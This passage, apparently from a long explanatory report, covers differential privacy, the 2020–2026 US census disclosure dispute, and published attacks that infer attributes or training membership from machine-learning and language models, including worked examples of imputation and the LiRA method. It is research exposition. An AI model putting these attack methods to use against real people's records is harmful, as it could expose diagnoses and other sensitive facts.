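| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |

Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, describe the same limit in terms of a test for whether someone took part. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-participants can correctly flag at most about 14% of participants. They regard this form of the guarantee as almost vacuous at ε = 3. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, point out that many people care more about absolute risk than relative risk, and that a large relative increase may matter little if the original risk was tiny.

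Differential privacy also handles the repeated releases that defeat k-anonymity. Two releases at ε = 0.5 together satisfy ε = 1 at worst, and an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the results or combining them with other data. However, each release uses up part of a limited privacy budget.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Facebook and its academic partners first planned to protect a dataset about shared web links with k-anonymity, but changed the plan after privacy researchers objected. The released version limits the influence of a single action, such as one click or one share. A limit of 0.001 per action is roughly equivalent to a limit of 1 for someone with 1,000 actions, and to a limit of 3, which is weaker protection, for someone with 3,000. Kifer, Messing and colleagues, whose work Facebook funded, report that the chosen value gave 99%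 of users protection close to the standard kind, and call it a compromise.

### Patterns that exist without the person

Differential privacy deliberately permits inferences about a person that don't depend on that person's data. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues discuss a study that followed American volunteers until 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer who sees a millennial chain-smoking can infer a high risk of lung cancer and raise the premium. The smoker may resent this, but the study can't have revealed the smoker's data, because it ended before the smoker was born.

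They conclude that an unwanted inference is a breach only if the person's own data caused it. In Jessie's case, the test uses an imaginary world in which the census office replaces her record with a fixed invented one, such as that of a 60-year-old white man, before it computes anything. Whatever an attacker infers about her in that world comes from facts about other people. Only the difference between what the attacker infers there and in the real world is a breach. Dalenius instead compared an attacker's beliefs before and after the release. By that standard, the discovery that smoking causes cancer violated every smoker's privacy.

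The same reasoning covers the Facebook Likes that Kosinski and colleagues used to predict sexual orientation. Kifer, Messing and colleagues note that researchers could learn those correlations with differential privacy and then apply them to anyone whose Likes are public. They attribute the loss to the user's decision to make the Likes visible, but concede that it might feel like a privacy harm to a user who didn't know what could be inferred from them. They also concede that someone might strongly prefer that nobody had done the analysis.

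Wang, Wang and colleagues think this view leaves out a real harm. In their example, a hospital reports that 100 of its patients are women from Alice's postcode and that 99 of these women have HIV. Anyone who knows that Alice is one of the 100 can infer that she almost certainly has HIV, and the inference would be just as strong if the hospital had deleted her record first. Adding noise to the counts does little to prevent this in large groups. By their formulas, at ε = 0.1 the noisy proportion is typically off by about 20 percentage points for a group of 100 patients, but by only about 2 for a group of 1,000.

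Defenders of differential privacy reply that Alice can't control what other people's records reveal about her. Wang, Wang and colleagues answer that the hospital can, because it decides what to publish, and that patients hand over their data trusting the hospital to protect them. They propose a cap on how confidently anyone can infer each diagnosis, with a lower cap for HIV than for flu. The hospital would meet the caps by publishing diagnoses for small groups of patients rather than for individuals. The researchers also show that no cap can be lower than the diagnosis's share of the whole table, so a common condition always stays easy to guess. The caps hold only if the hospital has anticipated what attackers know, which differential privacy doesn't require.

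### Relatives in the same data

The two views are hardest to distinguish when people's records resemble each other. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) gives the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are considering joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherits genes from Ada, so if both join, the results reflect two sources of information about her health, her own record and his. Some researchers have concluded that differential privacy depends on an unstated assumption that records are unrelated, and others have denied that it depends on any assumption.

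Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to a confusion of correlation with causation. Changing the record Ada submits can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely she and Byron resemble each other. Changing her genes could alter both records, so the probability could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). An attacker who sees the results can also learn about her from both records. Differential privacy limits each record's effect on the results, but it limits what an attacker can learn about Ada only with further assumptions. They cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets *from* you, which differential privacy protects, and secrets *about* you, which it may not.

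Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculated how much protection differential privacy still gives when people's records are correlated. If Athena has a twin whose record always matches hers, a guarantee of ε limits what an attacker can learn about her only to 2ε. At ε = 1, an attacker's 50% belief that she has a disease could rise to 88%, compared with 73% without the twin. With five people whose records are identical, it could rise to more than 99%.

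Real correlations are weaker. Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly everybody else's data can influence expectations about one person. If this total is at most 0.5 for everyone, the limit on learning is 4ε, and this limit loosens without bound as the total approaches 1. A small increase in correlation can sometimes greatly increase how much can be learned. A statistics office can use this result only if it can estimate the correlations, which is difficult for data on families, neighbourhoods or social networks.

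The two sides agree on nearly all of the mathematics. Differential privacy is good for assessing whether taking part adds to a respondent's risk, but not for deciding whether a society should run the analysis at all. The resulting pattern also exposes people who refuse to take part, so protecting them requires either keeping the pattern secret or restricting what insurers, employers and others may do with it.

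### The dispute over the US census

US law requires the Census Bureau to publish statistics and to keep the answers confidential. For the 2010 census it swapped data between selected households, as Nanayakkara and Hullman describe. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy under John Abowd, then its chief scientist and a co-author of the 2022 paper that defends the causal view. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials argued that faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to re-identify people. The Bureau had also simulated attacks on its older methods, rebuilding individual records from published tables and matching them to people. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that these attacks showed the older methods to be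 insufficient.

The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. Early tests alarmed many data users. Alabama officials sued to block the system, but the case ended without a ruling against it, and states drew their maps from the noisy figures.

If nearly everyone in an area belongs to one racial group, an attacker can guess a resident's race correctly without any leak from that resident's record. Nanayakkara and Hullman report that such inferences were a point of debate over the 2020 system, and add that preventing all of them would prevent most scientific knowledge.

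In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, so their statisticians can no longer choose to add it. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as age ranges instead of exact ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so it rules out the methods used for both the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The stated reason is that noise made people trust the statistics less.

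Data publishers also usually achieve k-anonymity by coarsening and withholding data, and these methods share some of its problems. If one table counts residents aged 30 to 39 and another counts those aged 30 to 38, subtraction gives the exact number of 39-year-olds, and there may be only one. An office that can't add noise has to check each new table against all the earlier ones. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking tools away doesn't remove the underlying trade-offs.

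The Census Bureau accepts that the new methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially about small areas and groups, but it is unclear by how much. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* used attendees' notes from an August statistics conference to report that officials there had confirmed that entire datasets would disappear. Hart heard the same officials clarify that they were discontinuing no products (*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if a product survives with fewer tables.

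The Bureau plans to release a trial version of its 2030 data in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the census. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026), an account of a Harvard panel that included Dwork, lists privacy protection among several disputed changes for 2030.

### A trained model as a release

A trained model is also a release computed from people's data, and developers can make its training differentially private by adding noise. In the formula, M is then the training procedure and the model is its output. If Marta's hospital trained its length-of-stay model this way at ε = 1, protecting each patient's records as a unit, a colleague who thought it 50% likely that she was in the data could become at most 73% sure, however often they queried the model. Real attacks may fall well short of this limit.

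For a language model, the choice of unit matters as much as it did for Facebook. If the guarantee is ε = 0.1 for each forum comment and Marta's 50 comments are all in the training data, the guarantee for her as a person weakens to ε = 5. Under that guarantee, an observer's belief about her could still rise from 50% to above 99%.

Even a strong differential privacy guarantee for each person would not protect Marta's posts on the knitting forum, because a model can learn what her symptoms suggest without depending on any one patient's writing. Differential privacy makes it harder to learn patterns found in only a few people's data. Three patients with the same unusual symptom have a joint limit of 3ε, so at a small ε the noise may hide the symptom, much as it hides small communities in a census. The model can still learn more common patterns, because the noise needed to protect each contributor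 is small compared with the evidence from everyone else.

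## Can an attacker learn the attributes of people in the training data?

Differential privacy limits what an attacker could learn from a model, but most models don't have that guarantee. Researchers find out what these models reveal by attacking them. In the usual attack, which Marta's colleague tried on the hospital's length-of-stay model, the attacker tries each possible value of a hidden field and keeps the one that best fits the model's behaviour.

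### The warfarin model

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, developed this attack for models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. Researchers often publish such models but keep the patient data private. Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether somebody could use a published model to infer a patient's genes.

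Their attacker knows some basic facts about the patient, such as age, race, height and weight, and the dose that doctors eventually settled on. The attacker also knows how common each genetic variant is and how far the model's predictions tend to be from the truth. Suppose that a patient takes 25 mg a week and that the relevant gene comes in three variants. The attacker runs the patient's details through the model once with each variant (the figures are invented):

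| Variant | How common it is | Dose the model predicts | How well 25 mg fits (0 to 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 35% | 42 mg | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| A/G | 40% | 33 mg | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| A/A | 25% | 24 mg | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The attacker scores each variant by multiplying how common it is by how well it fits. A/A is the rarest variant but gets 62% of the total score, so the attacker guesses it. If other fields are missing too, the attacker tries every combination and adds up the scores for each variant.

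The real models used the records of 2,644 patients. The attack guessed a patient's variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from the variants' frequencies alone. A model trained on patient records to predict the variants was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. The published dosing model therefore revealed nearly as much about the link between dose and genes as the private records would have.

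The attack was also about four points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. That difference depended on the patients' own records, but most of the attack's remaining accuracy would also apply to warfarin patients whose records were not in the training data.

### How much does the model add?

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom et al., 2017) defines an attacker's advantage as the success rate on people in the training data minus the success rate on people outside it. This applies the causal view of privacy, under which an inference is a breach only if the person's own data caused it.

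Another useful comparison is with imputation, which shows what the attacker could have guessed without the model. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 1,000 hospital patients smoke. Guessing from age, sex and postcode alone gives the correct answer for 800 patients, and also using the hospital's model raises that to 820. The attack is then 82% accurate, but the model contributed only two percentage points.

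Suppose the same attack is right about 81% of patients whose records the hospital left out of training. Then one of the two points comes from general patterns the model learned, and the other from the patients' own records. Withdrawing from the training data would protect a patient only against the inferences that depend on their own record. Even a two-point gain can matter if it comes from 20 people whose smoking the attacker can now infer with near certainty.

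In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much several attacks reveal beyond what imputation does. They trained one network on 50,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year, and another on 50,000 records drawn from patients at 441 Texas hospitals to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

Their first tests were black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The attack by Yeom and colleagues tries each possible value of the sensitive attribute, keeps the values for which a membership test indicates that the record was in the training data, and picks the most common of these. The confidence attack picks the value that makes the model most confident in the person's true outcome, such as a high income. A third attack multiplies that confidence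 by the imputer's estimate of how likely each value is.

| Method | Sex (census) | Race (census) | Sex (hospital) | Ethnicity (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Confidence attack | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

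On three of the four attributes, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as either attack that didn't use imputation. The confidence attack doesn't account for how common each value is, which probably explains why it got race right only 6% of the time.

The combined attack beat imputation by one to five points, and Jayaraman and Evans conclude that it poses no significant risk beyond imputation. The five-point gap on sex in the census data doesn't necessarily contradict this, because income alone could explain it. By their formulas, the attacker knows whether the person earns more than $90,000 and the imputer doesn't, and income differs between men and women.

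### Looking inside the model

Jayaraman and Evans argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure when the sensitive value is rare. In their main tests, the attacker gets 10,000 partial records from the training data and has to name the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (in the hospital data) or Asian (in the census data). Random guesses would be right 28% of the time for the hospital data and 6% for the census data.

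They also gave some attackers white-box access, which let the attackers inspect the model's internal workings. The model is a network of neurons, units that each turn an input into a number. The white-box attacker takes some complete records of other people, changes the ethnicity in all of them to Hispanic, and feeds them to the model. Some neurons respond more strongly to the records that already listed the person as Hispanic, because the other details fit that ethnicity. The attacker finds the ten neurons that do this most reliably and uses them to score the target records.

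The table shows how many of the 100 people named were correct, depending on how many complete records the attacker had.

| Attack | Hospital, 5,000 records | Hospital, 500 | Hospital, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Black-box, confidence only | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Black-box with imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
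| White-box, neurons only | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| White-box with imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model. With few records, the white-box attacks do much better than imputation, because the model supplies the population patterns that the attacker lacks. The largest gap in the table, 85 against 25 on the census, probably overstates this advantage. The imputer did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that it was badly trained and that a better one would have narrowed the gap.

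The model also exposed some people whom even the imputer with 5,000 records missed. In the hospital data, about 76 of the 10,000 patients looked non-Hispanic according to the imputer but scored very high on the white-box attack. About 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% of all patients. In the census data, only about four people fit this pattern, and three of them were Asian.

Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 exposed Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, although the new model had never processed their records, and 11 others became exposed. The attack evidently relied on what the model had learned from other people's records.

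Training with differential privacy didn't help either. At ε = 1, the white-box attack on the census model, with 5,000 records, improved slightly from 85 to 88 correct. On the hospital model, the attacker's advantage by Yeom and colleagues' measure was one point. Yet the model still improved imputation by 22 points for an attacker with only 50 records. The two figures are consistent because the first measures what a patient's own record adds and the second measures what the whole model adds.

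Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy at ε of 1 or less stopped their attack. Their dataset was about a twentieth of the size, so the noise probably hid the link between genes and dose as well as the individual patients. In simulated clinical trials, using models with ε of 5 or less also raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with giving everyone the same starting dose.

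Jayaraman and Evans accept that learning about a population does not threaten privacy when the patterns are already public, because the model then adds no risk. When the patterns are not public, they consider releasing the model a privacy risk. The same comparisons apply to synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble real records, because an attacker can train an imputer on it.

### A language model trained on doctors' notes

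A language model can also reproduce its training text, so an attacker may not have to guess. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that they trained further on 378,035 notes from 192 American family-medicine practices. The notes covered 26,948 patients, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and still contained their names.

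The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a medical note. At the lowest level, it received only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, sex and occupation. Higher levels added the patient's name and then some medications. The next level contained the kind of information in an appointment reminder, with the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice. The highest levels added parts of the patient's latest note.

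Text counted as copied if at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched the patient's real notes. The copied share rose from 4.8% at the lowest level to 85.6% at the highest. With only the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained copied text, which came from an average of 2.81 different notes.

Much of the copied text was harmless, though. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates such as "negative for chest pain". Of the copied passages, 45% also occurred in other patients' notes. Counting copied text therefore overstates how much the model reveals about an individual, but it can also miss disclosures that the model rewords.

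Ronaghi and colleagues separately tested whether the notes revealed six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they chose about 200 patients whose notes were in the training data and 200 whose notes weren't. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes. A model that only guessed from demographic facts should have done equally well on both groups.

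| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in training | Gain over patients not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The appointment details made a large difference. With them, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, which was 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for patients not in the training data. The HIV comparison is less reliable because the two matched groups of HIV-positive patients had noticeably different proportions of men and women.

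Adding parts of the latest note made the model copy more, but it did not reveal more diagnoses. The average AUC fell slightly, to 0.72 and then 0.71, though the samples differ somewhat because the researchers excluded patients whose diagnosis was already visible in those parts.

These AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV, averaged over all levels. When the model was given the appointment details and attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.7% of all training patients. At the same error rates, about 80% of such attributions would be correct across all training patients.

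OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each note disclosed a diagnosis. In a check of 300 notes, a human reviewer rejected 19 of its 51 positive verdicts, mostly because the note mentioned only symptoms. The team then reviewed all positive verdicts on the generated notes by hand and reversed 82% of them, so the published figures are more reliable than GPT-5's own judgements.

The model could memorise so much partly because it was trained on each note three times and because doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Removing names before training would probably reduce the risk, although the researchers didn't test this. They tested the model before any chatbot training, and that training could make it less likely to continue a note or more likely to answer questions about a patient.

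### What does a model associate with a name?

Ordinary people can't tell whether a commercial model's training data included them, but they can check what it produces when given their name. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2, a tool for doing this. Of the 458 European Union residents recruited for the study, 155 answered a survey and 303 used the tool with GPT-4o.

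Users entered their full name, chose three of 50 kinds of personal facts and typed in the true answers. They then rated GPT-4o's guesses, and its top guess was correct 45% of the time. The researchers emphasise that it was right at least 60% of the time for 11 kinds of facts, including sex (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%), native language (about 77%) and eye colour (over 70%). The 11 also include the number of people the user had killed, which only eight users chose, and awards received, which only three chose.

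Several results suggest that GPT-4o was mostly guessing. It named the right occupation for only two of 30 users, although 25 of them said the information was online. It got the date of birth right for two of 44 and the height for none of 47. It did much better on facts that have few possible values or can be guessed from a name. Accuracy was 50.3% for users who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for the rest. Accuracy was no higher for users with rare names (45.6%, against 50.0% for common names), although a rare name should make it easier for a model to connect stored facts to the right person.

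Other evidence could suggest that GPT-4o memorised facts about people. It was right 60.8% of the time about facts that users had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the time about other facts. But people often share facts that are easy to guess, such as their sex, so this difference could arise without any memorisation. Staufer and Morehouse also note that GPT-4o often recognised uncommon traits such as blue eyes, which it wouldn't do if it always named the most common trait.

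The tool's design complicates that argument because it gives GPT-4o a hint. For a blue-eyed user, it sends sentences such as "Jane Doe's eye color is bl" and asks the model to correct the last word. It also sends 20 versions with random pairs of letters, but those pairs always contain a vowel, so "bl" appears only if the user's own answer starts with those letters. The hint affects just five of the 105 sentences sent for each fact, and the tool adjusts for the model's answers about an unnamed person. The hint may therefore have little effect, but it makes the results for uncommon traits hard to interpret.

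GPT-4o and GPT-5, however, gave the dates of birth of famous people with a precision of at least 83%. A random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 attempts, so the models must have learned these dates from text about those people.

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a follow-up paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), concludes that the output alone can't show whether a model remembered a fact, inferred it from clues or guessed what is most common. To help identify remembered facts, researchers could adapt the imputation baseline. They would ask the model about invented people whose names suggest the same sex and nationality as a real user's, and count how often its answers fit the real user equally well. Only higher accuracy when asked about the real user would be evidence of stored facts.

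Users considered just 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, perhaps because they mostly asked about harmless facts. Fewer than 3% asked about their phone number, and about as few asked about their medical conditions. Even so, 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

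## Can a model reveal whose data it was trained on?

GPT-4o's answers about a name can't show whether its training data mentioned that person. In membership inference, the attacker already has a specific record, such as a document, a scan or a blood test, and tries to work out whether developers used it to train a model.

Learning that a person's data was used to train a model can reveal a diagnosis, as in the case of Marta, whose watch log came from a study of people with myasthenia gravis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. One published model predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everybody in its training data had cancer, which the blood test alone doesn't show. Someone who obtains a patient's results, perhaps from a hacked laboratory, and establishes that they were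 in the training data learns that the patient had cancer. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle describes how an insurer could learn that a former cancer patient's data helped train a tumour model and charge a higher premium without the patient ever finding out why.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out, however, that the attacker must already know a lot about the person, so detecting membership is not always a privacy risk. An attacker who has a full hospital record, for example, usually has the diagnosis already. The attack matters most when the record isn't sensitive but belonging to the group whose data trained the model is, or when a small part of the record is enough to detect membership.

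### Shadow models and likelihood ratios

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed the attack for machine-learning models and tested it on commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, but an attacker who sees only a model's outputs doesn't know how much more. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained shadow models, which imitate the target model. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could use its outputs to train a classifier to tell members from non-members, which they then applied to the target model's outputs.

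An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. This takes much less work than the shadow-model attack, and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* reports that it came surprisingly close to the same accuracy.

A single threshold ignores that some records are easier to classify than others. A model can be confident about a textbook case of pneumonia without having trained on it, whereas confidence about a very unusual case suggests that it did. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allowed for this with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models train on the target record. The attacker takes the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p ÷ (1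 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it, then calculates the target model's value for the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose that a hospital's model gives a probability of 97% to the correct diagnosis for each of two patients, which is 3.5 on the converted scale, and that all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. For the patient with an unusual illness, the shadow models average 4 with the record and 1 without it. The ratio is

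e^(−0.5² ÷ 2) ÷ e^(−2.5² ÷ 2) = e³ ≈ 20

so this level of confidence is about 20 times as likely if the patient was in the training data. For the patient with a textbook illness, the averages are 3.6 and 3.4. The ratio is 1, and the same 97% reveals nothing.

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most tests of their membership inference attack, but newer versions need only one or two. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a third public model for comparison, so they didn't have to train any models. Their attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, but the X-rays used in training and those not used came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals may have affected the results.

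### Certainty about a few people

Carlini and colleagues also argued for measuring these attacks differently, by reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both, so researchers can choose the threshold that gives the false-positive rate they want. Flagging records at random would make the two rates equal.

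This measure gives higher scores to attacks that are nearly certain about a few people. An attack that is always right about one user in 1,000 and guesses at random about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right about each user 50.05% of the time, but only the first exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on models that classify small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10:

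| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and a classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss threshold was mainly good at recognising non-members. In a similar test, only 48% of the photographs it most confidently identified as members actually were, which is worse than guessing. LiRA found 27.6% of members in CIFAR-100, a collection with more categories, but only 1.4% in a collection of Wikipedia text.

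### A coin-flip experiment on a language model

Testing these attacks on language models is difficult because developers rarely disclose their training data. Researchers often assume that Wikipedia pages from before 2017 were in the training data, and use pages written after 2023 as examples that were not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack this way that needs only a model's written output. The attack gives the model the start of a document several times and measures how much its continuations overlap with the real ending. The AUC was up to 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But newer pages also cover newer events, so an attack might detect a document's age instead of whether it was in the training data, a weakness that Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge.

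*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which documents to train on. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model processed them. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and matched the documents in each pair by source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict. They then chose one document from each pair by coin flip and re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents replacing some of the original text. The institute's own model had the same training apart from these substitutions, which made it a near-perfect reference.

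The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once. Training on a document raised the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the document left out. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But this trace was rarely enough to identify a single document:

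| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of seven methods) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| The model as it was before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The near-perfect reference | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

No real attacker would have the reference in the last row. With it, setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share of members found from 3.8% to 16.5%. Most of the improvement came from StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, and the attack found 52% of those.

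The probability that a flagged document is a member also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 documents and half are members. The attack flags 190 members (3.8% of 5,000) and 50 non-members (1% of 5,000), so 79% of the flagged documents are members. If only 100 of the 10,000 are members, the attack flags about four members and 99 non-members, so less than 4% of the flagged documents are members.

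Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues also inserted some scientific papers several times. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. The documents' effect on the model also faded during the stage, and those inserted near the start kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The training that turns the model into a chatbot removed little of what was left.

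A collection of documents is much easier to test than a single one. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the inserted document gained 0.0221 more than its partner on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the noise in any one pair is larger than the signal. Averaging 13 pairs divides the noise by √13, to about 0.0086, which makes the signal 2.6 times as large as the noise. A test that wrongly detects training 5% of the time will then detect real training about 80% of the time.

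People who write a lot may be more exposed than the results for single documents suggest, because an attacker could test all of one person's posts together. The attacker would still need a good reference model and comparable posts that the developers didn't train on.

### Near-perfect attacks on some patients

Knolle and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about medical models. For each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then calculated an AUC for each record, the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. They gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

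On average across all records, the attacks performed much like guessing, but they were almost perfect for a small group of patients. Larger models exposed many more people. In a collection of about 16,500 skin photographs, attacks on a small model did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any patient. Attacks on a much larger model, which had first been trained on 14 million ordinary photographs, reached that level for about one patient in ten.

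The researchers then examined the most exposed 1% of records. Among the emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31% more often. Mammograms with possible signs of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models had been trained only to estimate breast density.

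Knolle and colleagues favour the theory that a model has to memorise some details of an unusual record because general patterns don't help with it. Patients from small groups have more unusual records. But the correlation between a group's size and its exposure was only weak to moderate, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Some of these attacks also work without the full record. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

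Memorisation may harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's records changes a model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. In some cases the model's prediction seems to depend on who the patient is instead of on signs of disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

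### Why the two results are compatible

Banaei and colleagues report how many members an attack finds across a whole set of documents, whereas Knolle and colleagues calculate a separate result for each patient. If one patient in 1,000 has an AUC of 1 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005, almost the same as guessing. Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents into only one training run. Finding documents that are detectable in nearly every run would take many runs; Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each dataset.

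Measurement probably explains only part of the difference. Banaei and colleagues found a small shift across all the documents and no separate group of very exposed ones. Their model processed most of the inserted documents once, among 50 billion tokens. Diagnostic models are usually trained on far smaller datasets and process each record many times.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when a model processed its text once and the amount of text suited its size. Processing the same text ten times raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were easier to attack if the amount of text stayed the same, which agrees with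 the results on medical data. They weren't consistently easier to attack if the amount of text grew with the model.

Changing the order of the training data could flip the prediction for a single document from member of the training data to non-member. Of the 1,000 documents that one attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with about 500 for random picks. The researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

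The evidence on clinical language models is thinner. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), an early study of a model that answers questions about patients, found only a small difference between examples that were in the training data and examples that were not. It did not measure the risk to each patient separately, so a few patients could still be very exposed.

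### Can membership inference prove a case in court?

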